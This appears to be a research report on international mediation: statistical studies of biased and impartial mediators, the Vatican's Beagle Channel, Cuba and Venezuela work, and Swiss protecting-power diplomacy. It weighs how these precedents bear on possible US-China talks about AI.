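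Mediators can also seem more effective than they are if they choose easier conflicts. Svensson (2013), in *Research on Bias in Mediation*, reports that local mediators, such as religious leaders, raise the chance of a settlement but tend to choose the easiest conflicts.

Beber (2012), in *International Mediation, Selection Effects, and the Question of Bias*, argues that the mediators most likely to resolve a dispute are unlikely to get involved in it. This argument depends on the claim that biased mediators are relatively ineffective. If countries with a stake in the outcome are also the most eager to mediate, ineffective mediators will handle a large share of disputes. Beber supports the claim about bias with qualitative evidence, which makes it plausible but doesn't measure how much less effective biased mediators are.

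### Two centuries of disputes in the Americas

Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues, in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, addressed selection bias by including opportunities to mediate that countries didn't take. They studied disputes between states in the Western Hemisphere over territory, maritime areas and rivers from 1816 to 2001. For each year of each dispute, they listed all the states of the Americas and the major powers as potential mediators, which gave 168,031 opportunities to mediate. Countries took 276 of these, and 133 of those attempts produced an agreement. The study counted almost any third-party help as mediation, from good offices to arbitration.

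The study measured bias by how much a potential mediator traded with each side and how similar its alliances were to each side's. It distinguished the "challenger", which wanted to change the status quo, from the "target", which wanted to keep it. A country with the highest level of trade with the target was about 25 times as likely to mediate as one with the lowest, and about 21 times as likely to mediate successfully. Trade with the challenger made no clear difference.

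Crescenzi and colleagues take their results as support for Kydd's theory that bias makes a mediator credible. But their figure for success also depends on whether a country mediates at all, since a country that stays out can't broker an agreement. If attempts become 25 times as common and successes only 21 times as common, the share of attempts that succeed has not risen and may have fallen a little.

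A further test supports the same conclusion. Crescenzi and colleagues jointly estimated what leads a country to mediate and what leads its mediation to produce an agreement. Trade with the target still made mediation more likely, but it no longer had a clear effect on agreement. Of the four measures of bias, only similarity between the mediator's alliances and the challenger's still improved the chance of agreement, and that effect barely passed a lenient test of statistical significance. They conclude that mediators offer help where they expect it to work.

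This correction assumes that a mediator's power and the importance of the issue affect whether mediation happens but do not directly affect whether it succeeds. That is doubtful, because a powerful mediator can penalize refusal and important issues are probably harder to settle. The correction therefore weakens the case for biased mediators but does not show that bias is useless.

The same paper suggests another way for an impartial mediator to be credible. In Kydd's model such a mediator lies to prevent conflict, so Crescenzi and colleagues added a penalty for getting caught. Suppose a lie spares the mediator an expected loss of 10 from conflict, but getting caught brings a penalty of 40. The mediator will then tell the truth if the chance of getting caught is above 25 per cent, even if it doesn't care which side does better. A free press in the mediator's own country and international organisations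 that publish their own findings both raise that chance.

Countries that were more democratic mediated more often, and more of their efforts ended in agreement, but the effect on agreement also disappeared in the joint test. The United States accounted for about a third of the mediations. When the researchers left it out, a mediator's level of democracy no longer made a significant difference.

This kind of scrutiny would be weak in confidential AI talks. Journalists could check a mediator's public statements but would rarely know what the mediator had told each government about the other's unreleased models.

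### Biased mediators get different work

Gent and Shannon (2011), in *Bias and the Effectiveness of Third-Party Conflict Management Mechanisms*, also studied river, maritime and territorial claims. They argue that impartial third parties are more effective because they are given the work most likely to resolve a dispute. They found that biased third parties were more likely to provide good offices and less likely to do more demanding work such as arbitration. Settlement attempts that involved a biased third party also covered a narrower range of issues.

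Comparing the overall success rates of biased and impartial mediators therefore partly compares the roles they play. A country that only hosts talks between two governments will be credited with fewer agreements than a tribunal whose rulings both governments have promised to accept, regardless of whether the country or the tribunal favors one side.

Gent and Shannon's result also casts doubt on the common assumption that neutral mediators are gentle and biased ones forceful, since the third party carrying messages in a territorial dispute is often biased. An article in E-International Relations, an online academic publication, makes this assumption and then presents Svensson's results in favour of bias as contradicting the crisis study by Beardsley and colleagues, in which facilitation did most to reduce later tension. Both results can be right, because Beardsley and colleagues compared what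 mediators did, while Svensson compared whom they favoured.

Deciding what counts as a "major" AI incident would be close to arbitration, even though Washington and Beijing are not looking for an arbitrator. For that job, the two governments would probably insist on a group that neither saw as friendly to the other.

### Civil wars and the direction of bias

The best-known evidence for biased mediators comes from Svensson, who studied mediation in civil wars from 1989 to 2003 and judged a mediator's bias by which side it had previously supported. Mediators who favoured the government were particularly effective at producing negotiated settlements. According to Menninga's summary, those who favoured the rebels had no effect on the chance of an agreement.

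Svensson attributes the difference to the rebels' commitment problem. A peace deal gives rebels recognition and some power, and the government fears they will use these to seize more. Rebels can ease that fear by accepting a mediator who sides with the government, whereas one who sides with the rebels would not reassure it.

Bias also affected the content of agreements. In a study of the peace agreements signed since 1989, Svensson found that biased mediators were more likely than neutral ones to secure power-sharing, the return of displaced civilians and security guarantees from third parties. Those who favoured rebels tended to get political power-sharing and guarantees, while those who favoured governments tended to get regional power-sharing and amnesties for the government's side. Svensson calls these agreements better because earlier research had linked such terms to lasting peace,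 but that link is weaker evidence than observing that peace lasted under these agreements.

When several mediators worked together, Svensson counted the whole effort as biased if any one of them had a bias. Some of the successes credited to biased mediators therefore came from mixed teams of biased and impartial mediators, which Svensson suggests may be particularly effective.

He also thinks biased mediators can "deliver" their own side by getting it to make concessions. *Mediator Impartiality and Mediator Interest* (Lee, 2013) gives an example from a dispute between states. When Henry Kissinger's shuttle diplomacy between Egypt and Israel stalled in March 1975, the United States blamed Israel and signed no new arms deals with it until September, when Egypt and Israel concluded an interim agreement on Sinai. Egypt knew the Americans were close to Israel, and accepted them as mediators partly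 because of what they could get Israel to do.

Lee analysed 294 mediations by states in disputes between other states from 1945 to 1999. Lee argues that impartiality makes the two sides trust a mediator's fairness, while a strong interest in the dispute makes them trust that it will commit the necessary resources. Neither quality predicted success by itself, but the two added together did. This may be because a country with a great deal at stake is often close to one side, while a country with no favourite often has little at stake, so strength in one quality is offset by weakness in the other. On this evidence, the best mediator would be fairly impartial and care a good deal about the result.

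An impartial mediator can also help by bringing in a biased one. Svensson describes how Sweden, in the late 1980s, mediated between the United States and the Palestine Liberation Organization instead of between Israel and the Palestinians. This helped turn the United States from Israel's supporter into a peace broker. Many now see that change as a more lasting achievement than the direct talks Norway later arranged.

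### Balance between mediators

Almost half of the civil war mediation efforts between 1989 and 2005 involved more than one mediator. Menninga measured how far the biases in each team offset one another, and found that balanced teams, with mediators close to each side, were more likely to get an agreement signed. The explanation, which extends Svensson's, is that the government and the rebels each have a friendly mediator who can reassure them and give them credible information about the opponent.

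The advantage held only for small teams. With larger teams, the two sides may shop around for the most favourable forum and the mediators may send them conflicting messages, as happened in Burundi. Balance also affected whether the agreement stopped the violence, but Menninga describes those effects as unexpected, so the evidence that balance helps is clearer for reaching an agreement than for keeping it.

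*Leanings and Dealings* reports a similar pattern among international organisations that mediated civil wars between 1975 and 2004. Organisations whose member states supported both sides did better than those whose members had stayed out of the conflict. Even-handedness therefore seems to work better when it comes from members favouring opposing sides than when it comes from members having no stake in the conflict.

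These results are the closest thing to statistical support for using two mediators, one trusted in Washington and one in Beijing. But selection could explain part of them, because a balanced team forms only when friends of both sides want to take part, and by then the war may already be easier to settle. If so, assembling such a team early would achieve less than the averages suggest.

### How much bias the two sides will accept

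A single mediator might do nearly as well if its bias is mild. In *Biased Mediation*, Kim and Lee (2024) modelled two sides that decide whether to accept a mediator before it starts work. When each side is hiding a lot, both will accept a mediator whose bias is not too strong, and it keeps the peace as effectively as an impartial one.

A biased mediator gives its favourite a larger share, but the other side can still accept the mediator if a settlement becomes likely enough to make up for its smaller share. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an impartial mediator would offer the disfavoured side 50 points with an 80 per cent chance of a deal, and that conflict would leave it with 5. It would get 41 points on average. A biased mediator who offered it 45 points with a 90 per cent chance of a deal would also give it an average of 41, so it would have no reason to object. If the biased mediator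 offered only 40 points, the disfavoured side would refuse the mediator, because even a guaranteed deal would be worth less than 41.

If Kim and Lee are right, historical comparisons could easily mislead researchers into concluding that bias is harmless. Strongly biased mediators would rarely appear in the data because one side would have turned them away, and among the mediators who did appear, bias would seem to make no difference.

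Robert Rauchhaus defended impartial mediators more strongly in 2006. His model separates what a mediator knows from whom it favours. According to Crescenzi and colleagues, he expected both biased and impartial mediators to be effective, but impartial ones generally to do better. In his model, a mediator's preference for a middle outcome can be enough to keep it honest.

An example created for this report, not taken from Rauchhaus, shows how. Suppose State A can demand either 50 or 20 points out of 100. Any opponent will accept a demand for 20, but a resolved one will fight rather than concede 50. The mediator loses one point for each point A's share is above or below 50, and it loses *c* if there is a conflict.

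- If its evidence suggests a weak opponent, with a 10 per cent chance of conflict, honesty costs the mediator 0.1*c* on average. A false warning costs it 30, because A then settles for 20.
- If its evidence suggests a resolved opponent, with an 85 per cent chance of conflict, honesty costs it 30. False reassurance costs it 0.85*c*.

The mediator is therefore honest in both cases if *c* is between about 35 and 300. A can believe the mediator's warning because the mediator doesn't like what it recommends.

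In the earlier example, however, where A chose between demanding 80 and 50, the same mediator would falsely warn A that its opponent was resolved, because the lie would produce the even split the mediator wanted. A mediator who prefers an even split is thus more believable when it advises a government to accept less than half than when it advises it to accept exactly half. Two governments that disagree about what an even bargain on AI would look like could also disagree about when to believe such a mediator.

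### Whether the results apply to the United States and China

None of these findings comes from disputes between two great powers over limits on a technology. Some of the studies cover civil wars, which by definition are not disputes between great powers. Others cover disputes over territory, seas and rivers, not technology. These could include a few between major powers with land in the Americas, such as the United States and Britain, but too few to show much about great powers in general. Lee's 294 mediations and Savun's study also cover conflicts between states, but their results average many kinds of dispute. Lee's two detailed case studies cover a dispute between Malaya and Indonesia over Borneo and a border dispute between North and South Yemen.

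The closest precedents are in nuclear arms control. Of the treaties already described, only the test ban involved mediators, and one treaty isn't enough to estimate a success rate for either biased or impartial mediators. Whether the statistical results apply to AI therefore depends on whether the explanations for them would hold there too.

Svensson's explanation for the success of government-biased mediators would not apply to the United States and China. It assumes that a recognised government fears what weaker rebels will do with new power. Both countries are recognised governments, and each fears that the other would exploit an AI agreement. A mediator friendly to Washington might reassure the Americans about Chinese cheating but would do little to ease Chinese fears about the Americans.

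The findings on balanced mediation fit the United States and China better because they concern fears on both sides. But a balanced pair of mediators would lack some of what makes biased mediators useful in a civil war. No friend of China could secure Beijing's agreement the way the United States secured Israel's, and no third party could give either country a credible security guarantee. The pair would have to work mainly by supplying information each government could believe.

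The usual measures of bias would also be hard to apply. Many plausible mediators trade heavily with both countries, so their trade with either one is weak evidence of which side they favor. A single score for the whole dispute would hide the bias of a mediator who sided with the United States on one issue and China on another.

A mediator's knowledge is probably the quality whose value varies least between types of dispute, since governments hide information in trade talks as well as wars. In *Third-party knowledge and success in civil war mediation*, Wiegand, Rowland-Carlin and Keels argue that combatants have reasons to mislead a mediator, and that experienced diplomats who know the country, the combatants and local civil society are harder to fool. A mediator in AI talks would need to know the laboratories, chips and officials in both countries comparably well. A diplomat who knew only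 the officials would struggle to tell whether a government was exaggerating what its models could do.

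## What the Vatican has achieved as a mediator

In 1978 the Vatican helped Argentina and Chile avoid a war over the Beagle Channel, at the southern tip of South America, and in 1984 it helped them sign a treaty. It did this without an army or much money. This is the main modern example of papal mediation, and supporters of a Vatican role in AI talks cite it as a precedent.

### The Beagle Channel, 1977 to 1984

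Chile and Argentina both claimed three barren islands, Picton, Nueva and Lennox. A treaty of 1881 gave Chile every island south of the Beagle Channel but did not define the channel's eastern end, so each country drew the channel on the side of the islands that suited its claim. By the 1970s, the law of the sea had changed and a coastal state could expect an economic zone of 200 miles, so whoever owned the islands might also control a large area of the South Atlantic.

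In 1971 Chile and Argentina agreed to binding arbitration under the British Crown. Five judges from the International Court of Justice heard the case, and in May 1977 the award gave all three disputed islands to Chile. Argentina declared it void the following January. Laudy's *The Vatican Mediation of the Beagle Channel Dispute* draws on interviews with negotiators from both sides to describe what followed. Direct talks failed in October 1978 and both countries mobilised. Chile wanted to go back to the court, but Argentina indicated it would treat this as grounds for war. On 12 December the two foreign ministers agreed within minutes that the Pope should mediate. President Jorge Videla of Argentina had approved the choice, but later that day the Argentine minister telephoned to say that the ruling junta had stripped Videla of his authority.

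According to one report, Argentina set its invasion for 22 December and bad weather delayed it by a day. On the morning of 23 December, Pope John Paul II told both governments that he was sending an envoy. He already knew of the plan but had apparently meant to wait until after Christmas. George Landau, the American ambassador in Chile, had learned from US intelligence that an attack was imminent and warned the Vatican. His warning may have brought the Pope's decision forward by a few critical days.

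The envoy, Cardinal Antonio Samorè, told reporters in Buenos Aires that he was neither an arbiter nor a mediator and had come only to offer his good offices, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Vatican in bid to end Beagle row*. He crossed the Andes four times and gave the two presidents about equal time, even when he had little to discuss in Chile. He soon began drafting proposals as well as carrying messages. On 8 January 1979 the foreign ministers met in Montevideo to sign a formal request for papal mediation. When they arrived, Samorè showed them for the first time an extra passage in which both countries renounced force and promised to pull back their troops. The Argentines deliberated for some time and then signed.

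The mediation began in Rome that May. Samorè kept the delegations apart, questioned each at length and cut hostile language from the proposals they sent each other. He also promised that no concession would bind anyone until a final treaty. Laudy compares this to holding information in escrow, and it resembles how the confidential mediator works in Hörner and colleagues' model. The arrangement brought out candid answers, but in September 1980 the two sides were still too far apart to agree.

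John Paul II made his own proposal on 12 December 1980. Chile would keep all the islands but only a narrow band of sea around them. Argentina would get navigation rights, a few facilities on the islands and jurisdiction over a much wider band of ocean farther out. The two countries would share the resources of both bands, which the Pope called the Sea of Peace. Chile accepted within a month. Argentina never formally replied, although in March 1981 it sent a note objecting that it would get no islands and that Chile would reach too far into the Atlantic.

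Almost three years of stalemate followed. In 1981 each country arrested some of the other's officials, and Argentina closed the border. In 1982 Argentina announced that it would not renew a treaty that gave Chile the right to go to the International Court. Both times Samorè put the islands aside and worked on the new quarrel. The second quarrel took nine months to settle.

Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in April 1982, lost them to Britain in June, and returned to elected government in December 1983. The new president, Raúl Alfonsín, had campaigned on a promise to end the conflict with Chile. The Vatican made a last proposal in June 1984, and Argentina and Chile both accepted it. Argentine voters backed the resulting treaty that November by 82 per cent to 16.

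### What the mediation caused

The case that the Vatican prevented a war is strong. Every negotiator Laudy interviewed said that Argentina and Chile would have fought in the winter of 1978–79 if the Pope had not stepped in. The negotiators may remember their own success generously, but the evidence of an invasion order supports them. Nothing else seemed likely to stop the attack, since direct talks had ended and American pressure on Argentina to reduce its forces at the border had failed.

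The treaty owed much more to Argentine politics. Argentina's negotiators confirmed that no agreement was possible while the junta ruled. Videla told the Pope's ambassador that if he did not order the invasion, extremists in the junta would replace him. Giving up the islands threatened the men who governed Argentina, even though a war would have hurt the country. There may therefore have been no terms that both governments preferred to the alternatives, however clever the proposal, unlike in Fearon's bargaining model.

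The Vatican's mediation between Argentina and Chile influenced the terms of their settlement. The papal proposal separated ownership of the islands from control of the sea around them, which the British arbitration could not do because its judges had to answer a narrow legal question. But an Argentine and a Chilean diplomat worked out the crucial revision themselves, in The Hague in July 1983. Argentina would give up the islands and the facilities on them, and Chile would give up its share of the Argentine zone. The fastest progress came in 1984, when the delegations mostly met directly, but by then Argentina also had a government that wanted to settle, so the progress may not have been due to direct talks.

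The Vatican may have only postponed a war between Argentina and Chile over the Beagle islands. Basilio Lami Dozo, who commanded Argentina's air force in 1982, later said that the junta planned to take the islands once it held the Falklands. If he was right, Britain's victory removed the threat. The delay was still valuable because the islands stayed the same in the meantime. A delay would be worth less in a dispute over AI models, which developers replace every few months.

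Laudy calls the Pope "a neutral mediator with leverage", which many theories of mediation treat as an unlikely combination. Chile wanted a mediator Argentina could not ignore, and Argentina wanted one who would not feel bound by the British award. The United States satisfied neither country. It had suspended arms sales to both over human rights and had little influence with either. The Pope had a large following in both countries. Samorè used the press to scold the leaders for their stubbornness, and the Church organised peace rallies, pilgrimages and special masses. A papal appeal also gave the junta a way to call off an invasion without appearing to back down to Chile.

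### Cuba and Venezuela

The Vatican played a much smaller part in the opening between the United States and Cuba. The two governments had broken off relations in 1961, and in 2013 their officials began secret talks, mostly in Canada, which hosted them but did not take part. In the summer of 2014 Pope Francis wrote to Presidents Barack Obama and Raúl Castro, urging them to resolve the cases of prisoners each country held. Cardinal Jaime Ortega of Havana delivered the letters in person. That autumn both delegations went to the Vatican and stated in front of Vatican officials what each had agreed to do. On 17 December the two presidents announced a prisoner exchange and the restoration of diplomatic relations.

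Obama and Castro had both decided to make a deal before their delegations reached Rome. The Vatican acted as a witness and gave each president a respected backer for a decision that would anger some people at home. It could vouch for the first promises at little risk because anyone could see whether a prisoner had come home. The longer-term promises were easier to break. Donald Trump reversed much of the opening to Cuba during his first term, and the Vatican could not penalize him for it.

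Catholic public opinion can't have put much pressure on these talks, because the public did not know about them. The Vatican can therefore be useful without a Catholic following on both sides. Its mediation in Venezuela failed even though most people there are Catholic.

In October 2016 Venezuela's electoral authorities halted a petition for a referendum on removing President Nicolás Maduro. Maduro met Pope Francis a few days later, and at the end of the month the government and the opposition opened talks, assisted by a Vatican envoy and three former heads of government. The opposition postponed a march on the presidential palace. On 1 December Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the Vatican's secretary of state, called in a letter for humanitarian aid, an election timetable, the release of prisoners and the return of the elected assembly's powers. The government took offence, the opposition stopped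 attending within days, and the process had collapsed by January.

The talks more likely failed because Maduro gained from delay than because the Vatican misunderstood Venezuela, where Parolin had been the papal ambassador until 2013. If voters had removed Maduro before 10 January 2017, Venezuela would have held a new presidential election. After that date, his vice-president would have served out the term. Maduro could therefore benefit from talks that produced no agreement, as long as they lasted until January. A government that believes it is catching up with its rival in AI, or pulling ahead, could have the same reason to welcome a long mediation.

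### Wiaterek's three scenarios

In *Could the Vatican mediate US-China AI peace?*, Joanna Wiaterek suggests three ways the Vatican could help. Two of them rely on the Pontifical Academy of Sciences, an international body of scientists that the Vatican hosts. Its members include Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind.

The least ambitious proposal is a study week at which leading American and Chinese scientists would discuss the gravest risks of AI and write a report on how each side sees the threat. The Academy held a similar week on disarmament in 2010, before a conference to review the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Wiaterek accepts that the result might be mainly academic and that one meeting would not create a lasting channel for communication.

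A recurring forum would address the second problem. Scientists from both countries would meet about every six months to compare forecasts and safety concerns, much as scientists from both sides of the Iron Curtain discussed nuclear weapons at the Academy in the 1980s. They would have to keep meeting even when relations were bad, and their conclusions might still not reach security officials or the laboratories.

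In the third scenario, Pope Leo XIV would receive American and Chinese officials to negotiate a binding agreement to slow the AI arms race. Wiaterek thinks even unsuccessful talks could raise public awareness, but warns that the talks might seem idealistic unless scientists had done preparatory work first. The Vatican could not enforce an agreement, and AI companies make some of the key decisions.

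The Beagle and Cuban cases, which Wiaterek cites as precedents for these official talks, support a more limited role for the Vatican. In the Beagle case, it waited years for an Argentine government that would accept its terms, and in the Cuban case it witnessed terms that officials had negotiated elsewhere. The Vatican has never persuaded two reluctant great powers to accept a binding limit on a technology.

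The Vatican's role in the Cuban talks would be easier to copy. American and Chinese officials could agree privately on which AI incidents they would report, then each declare that commitment at the Vatican, which would act as witness. But the Vatican could not see whether a laboratory had failed to report an escaped model, whereas it could see whether a prisoner had been released. The ceremony would only make a breach slightly more embarrassing if someone else exposed it.

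The study week has a precedent that Wiaterek does not mention. In February 2017 Huang Jiefu, a former Chinese vice-minister of health, attended an Academy meeting on organ trafficking. Critics objected to his invitation because China had taken organs from executed prisoners. But his visit shows that a prominent Chinese figure could go to the Vatican to discuss a sensitive technical subject, even though China and the Vatican had no diplomatic relations.

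### The Holy See's AI diplomacy in 2026

The Holy See, the papal government that conducts the Vatican's diplomacy, has been unusually active on AI this year. Pope Leo made AI the subject of his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, dated 15 May. An encyclical is one of the highest forms of Catholic teaching, and he addressed this one to everyone, not only Catholics. When he presented it on 25 May, he said that AI "needs to be disarmed", according to the Arms Control Association's *The Pope’s Historic Encyclical* (2026), meaning that people must stop it from becoming an instrument of domination, exclusion and death. In the encyclical, he also warns against concentrating power in a small technological elite.

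In July the Vatican hosted an assembly of Nobel laureates and others at Castel Gandolfo, the papal summer residence. Much of the initiative came from outside groups. The Peace and Health Blog's *Global Nobel Laureates call for the abolition of nuclear weapons* (2026) credits the idea to a physicians' organisation, IPPNW, and an existing assembly of laureates. Pugwash's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* (2026) says that Pugwash, an organisation of scientists concerned with nuclear weapons, helped organise the July event.

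The participants issued a declaration at Rome's city hall on 16 July. Its text, the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), insists that no automated system should ever make the final decision to launch a nuclear weapon, which is close to what Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima. Other demands go much further than either government has gone:

- a treaty against "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command and launch systems
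- a ban on fully automated AI self-improvement unless people can monitor and halt it
- a "coordinated slowdown" of frontier AI, with shared verification

The Rome declaration on limits for AI was published without a list of signatories, and accounts of who signed it are vague. Catholic World Report's *Echoing Pope Leo XIV, experts sign Rome declaration on limits for AI* (2026) reports more than 200 signatories. Diaz-Maurin's *AI for peace* (2026) reports that over a dozen Nobel laureates signed, while Religion Watch's *On/File* (2026) reports that 30 laureates and about 20 leading AI researchers attended. The Elders' *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026) names two signatories, Juan Manuel Santos, the former president of Colombia, and Denis Mukwege, a Congolese surgeon.

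None of these accounts names a Chinese signatory. *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) mentions AI experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind but none from a Chinese company. Some Chinese scientists may have attended without attracting attention, but the meeting is much better evidence that the Vatican can gather Western researchers and peace campaigners than that it can bring the United States and China together.

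Brian Schmidt, a Nobel laureate in physics who took part, argued that few other hosts could have assembled such a varied group, and that the Pope could reach two billion people. About a fifth of American adults are Catholic, but less than one per cent of people in China are, and the Chinese state also controls what churches may say. China would have no equivalent of the rallies and masses that put pressure on Argentina and Chile.

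The Holy See made a further appeal in October, on autonomous weapons. It has supported a binding treaty on them for years, so it would enter any talks on military AI with a published position. EWTN News' *Nobel laureates meet Pope Leo XIV to discuss AI’s impact on world* (2026) reported on 2 December that more than 20 Nobel laureates had since come to Rome for another summit on AI and peace and met Leo.

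These positions don't make the Pope partial to the United States or China, but a slowdown could still favour one of them. It might preserve the American lead or give China time to catch up, depending on the terms. A pope known to fear an AI arms race would also have the credibility problem that Kydd found in mediators who only want peace.

### Beijing, Taiwan and an American pope

China and the Holy See have had no diplomatic relations since 1951. The Holy See recognises Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its own territory, and Beijing wants that recognition to end before relations resume. If Xi accepted the Pope as a mediator, he would be giving an important role to one of about a dozen states that still recognise Taiwan. Talks about AI would make this more awkward, since Taiwanese factories produce most of the advanced chips that the two powers are arguing about.

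The lack of an embassy is also a practical disadvantage. In 1978 the Pope had ambassadors in both capitals, and Videla told one of them about the invasion. Today the Pope has an ambassador in Washington but none in Beijing. The Chinese Communist Party is officially atheist and demands that Chinese Catholics resist foreign control. Its leaders could therefore lose face by appearing to obey a papal appeal like the one that helped the Argentine junta save face.

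Leo is the first American pope, which could make officials in Beijing wary, but his criticism of the treatment of immigrants in the United States may also trouble Washington. In 2025, a year before the encyclical, Vice-President JD Vance, a convert to Catholicism, told the New York Times that the American government was not equipped to give full moral leadership on AI and that he thought the Church was. Vance was welcoming moral guidance, which is a much smaller step than inviting the Pope to help set limits on American companies.

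The Holy See has had an agreement with Beijing on the appointment of bishops since September 2018. The text is secret, but the Vatican describes it as giving the Pope the final word on candidates who emerge from a Chinese process. The two sides have renewed it three times, most recently in October 2024 for four years. Beijing has therefore been willing to deal with the Vatican, repeatedly and in confidence, on who may lead Chinese Catholics, which is a much more politically sensitive matter than allowing a few scientists to attend a study week.

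The agreement gives less reason to think the Vatican could respond effectively if China broke a promise. In April 2023 the Chinese authorities installed Shen Bin as bishop of Shanghai without the Pope's consent. Francis complained, then recognised the appointment three months later. He had good pastoral reasons, since a rupture could have hurt millions of Chinese Catholics. But the Vatican's concern for them also gives Beijing leverage over it.

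In 2020 Mike Pompeo, then Secretary of State, publicly warned the Vatican that renewing the agreement with China would endanger its moral authority. The contacts that make the Vatican more acceptable in Beijing could therefore make it less trusted in Washington, particularly if it had to judge whether China was keeping an AI commitment. A scientific meeting would not require that judgment, and the Academy could gauge Beijing's interest by inviting Chinese AI researchers to the next one.

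## What Switzerland and Norway have achieved as mediators

Unlike the Vatican, Switzerland and Norway have embassies in both Washington and Beijing, and both employ diplomats who specialise in helping other governments negotiate. Switzerland mostly hosts talks and carries messages, while Norway is known for staying with a peace process for years and paying many of its costs.

### How a protecting power works

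When two countries break off diplomatic relations, each can ask a third country, called a protecting power, to look after its interests in the other. Switzerland first acted as one in the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71. It represented American interests in Cuba from 1961 to 2015 and has represented them in Iran since 1980.

Most of the work is routine. Swiss officials help American citizens with paperwork, visit American prisoners, look after embassy property and pass notes between the two foreign ministries. Mavris, in *‘Crown jewel’ or diplomatic relic?*, quotes Laurent Goetschel, who directs the Swisspeace research institute, calling Switzerland "essentially a postman". EDA's *Fremde Interessen* (2008), a legal opinion from the Swiss foreign ministry, sets out the limits of the role. A protecting power acts in the name of the country it represents, so it has no real mediating role. It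 can claim only the rights that country's own diplomats would have had, and all three governments must agree on what the job covers. A Swiss ambassador can deliver an American warning in Tehran, but has no authority under the mandate to propose a compromise or rule on who broke a promise.

The Geneva Conventions, the treaties that protect victims of war, allow a more intrusive mandate, under which a protecting power also checks how a government at war treats prisoners and civilians. Governments have almost never agreed to this, even when they were willing to let Switzerland carry their messages. In 1971 India accepted Switzerland as its channel to Pakistan but denied having consented to any oversight. During the Falklands war Argentina did not answer the Swiss request. According to EDA, no such mandate was in force anywhere in 2007.

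Fischer (2010), in *Talking to the Bearded Man*, uses Swiss and American archives to show that the Swiss sometimes did more in Cuba than deliver letters. In September 1965, Cuban leader Fidel Castro announced that anyone who wanted to leave for the United States could go by boat from the port of Camarioca. Thousands tried, and several people died. The Swiss ambassador, Emil Stadelhofer, followed guidelines from Washington but did all the face-to-face bargaining with Castro. By November, the United States and Cuba had agreed on an airlift that took about 260,000 Cubans to Florida before it ended in 1973.

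The Swiss also helped negotiate an agreement on aircraft hijackers. The United States proposed one in December 1968, but Cuba gave vague replies for years. It became interested only after several hijackings by criminals in the autumn of 1972, and the two governments concluded the agreement the following February. Hijackings to Cuba then practically stopped. Fischer wonders whether a more inventive ambassador could have got a deal sooner, but admits that this is speculation. In 1976, after a bomb destroyed a Cuban airliner, Castro renounced the agreement, and a protecting power could do nothing about it.

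### Messages in a crisis

The effect of Switzerland's most famous message is probably the hardest to establish. On 22 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the United States planned to photograph Soviet missile sites in Cuba at night, using flares that might sound like bombs. The Swiss foreign ministry (FDFA) says in *1962 Cuban Missile Crisis* (2023) that Stadelhofer persuaded Castro that the flights were not preparation for bombing.

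Fischer finds the story plausible but notes that it comes from a Swiss diplomat's memoir and no document confirms it. Soviet forces, not Cuban ones, controlled the air defences around the missile sites, so the warning may have gone to the wrong government. Five days later a Soviet missile did shoot down an American reconnaissance plane. An AI warning could fail in the same way if it reached a foreign ministry quickly but took a day to reach the laboratory running the system.

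The evidence is better for January 2020, after an American drone strike killed Qassem Soleimani, Iran's most powerful general. According to The Times of Israel's *Swiss back channel helped defuse US-Iran tensions after Soleimani strike*, which relays the Wall Street Journal, within hours the White House sent an encrypted fax to a sealed room in the Swiss embassy in Tehran, warning Iran not to escalate. The Swiss ambassador delivered it by hand to Iran's foreign minister. The minister's first answer was angry, but later messages were calmer.

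Iran then fired missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops. It sent word through the Swiss that this was its retaliation and that it would stop there, according to The Asia Business Daily's *US and Iran Reverse Crisis Through Secret Messages via Swiss Embassy*, which cites the New York Times. The United States did not strike back.

Neither the United States nor Iran wanted a full war, so they might have stepped back anyway. But leaders on both sides were making public threats, and the private Swiss channel let them speak more moderately without their supporters hearing. The Swiss did not have to vouch for Iran's promise, because the United States would know within a day or two whether more missiles were coming. A Chinese assurance that an AI system had malfunctioned would be much harder to test.

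The channel has been less useful since then. Swissinfo's *Iran-Israel tensions* reports that Iran said it gave the United States 72 hours' notice of its April 2024 attack on Israel, but Washington said the Swiss message arrived only when the strikes were under way. In February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. On 2 March the Swiss foreign ministry told Reuters that the channel was still working in both directions (*US-Iran diplomatic channel remains open, Switzerland says*, 2026). But the foreign minister, Ignazio Cassis, said in Arab News' *Middle East war risks becoming unpredictable* that although neither side had renounced the channel, "currently, it does not apply", because the two were communicating by force.

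Other countries mediated between the United States and Iran in 2026. Oman did so in Geneva shortly before the war, and Pakistan took the lead after it began. Welti (2026) argues in *Switzerland’s former ambassador to Iran* that neither the Americans nor the Iranians fully trust Pakistan, which bombed Iranian territory in 2024, and that Switzerland would be a safer choice. The United States and Iran still preferred Pakistan, perhaps because it had more influence in the region.

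In June, the United States and Iran met at Bürgenstock, a Swiss mountain resort, to discuss how to carry out a memorandum they had just signed. FDFA's *Memorandum of Understanding between the USA and Iran* (2026) describes Switzerland as the "facilitator" and Pakistan and Qatar as the mediators. Switzerland provided the hotel and soldiers and closed the airspace, while Pakistan and Qatar issued the joint statement on the results, which included a plan to reach a final agreement within 60 days.

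The United States and China have embassies in each other's capitals, so they don't need a protecting power. They could still ask Switzerland to keep a backup line ready in case one of them stopped answering the incident channel, as China stopped military talks after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. The people running the line would need to understand AI well enough to relay a technical warning accurately, and messages would have to travel much faster than a hand-delivered fax.

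### Geneva as a venue

On 10 and 11 May 2025, American and Chinese negotiators met at a villa in Geneva after a tariff war had nearly stopped trade between their countries. The United States agreed to cut its tariffs on Chinese goods from 145 per cent to 30 per cent, and China agreed to cut its tariffs on American goods from 125 per cent to 10 per cent, both for 90 days. The talks were the first breakthrough in the dispute, and at the end of May China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, thanked Switzerland for its help.

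Geneva gave the American and Chinese delegations neutral ground when neither wanted to appear to be asking for a truce. But the serious damage that tariffs were doing to both economies probably explains the agreement better than the location does. Within a month, each government had accused the other of breaking the agreement. Negotiators repaired it in London in June, then met in Stockholm, Madrid and Kuala Lumpur, so other cities could apparently serve as well as Geneva had.

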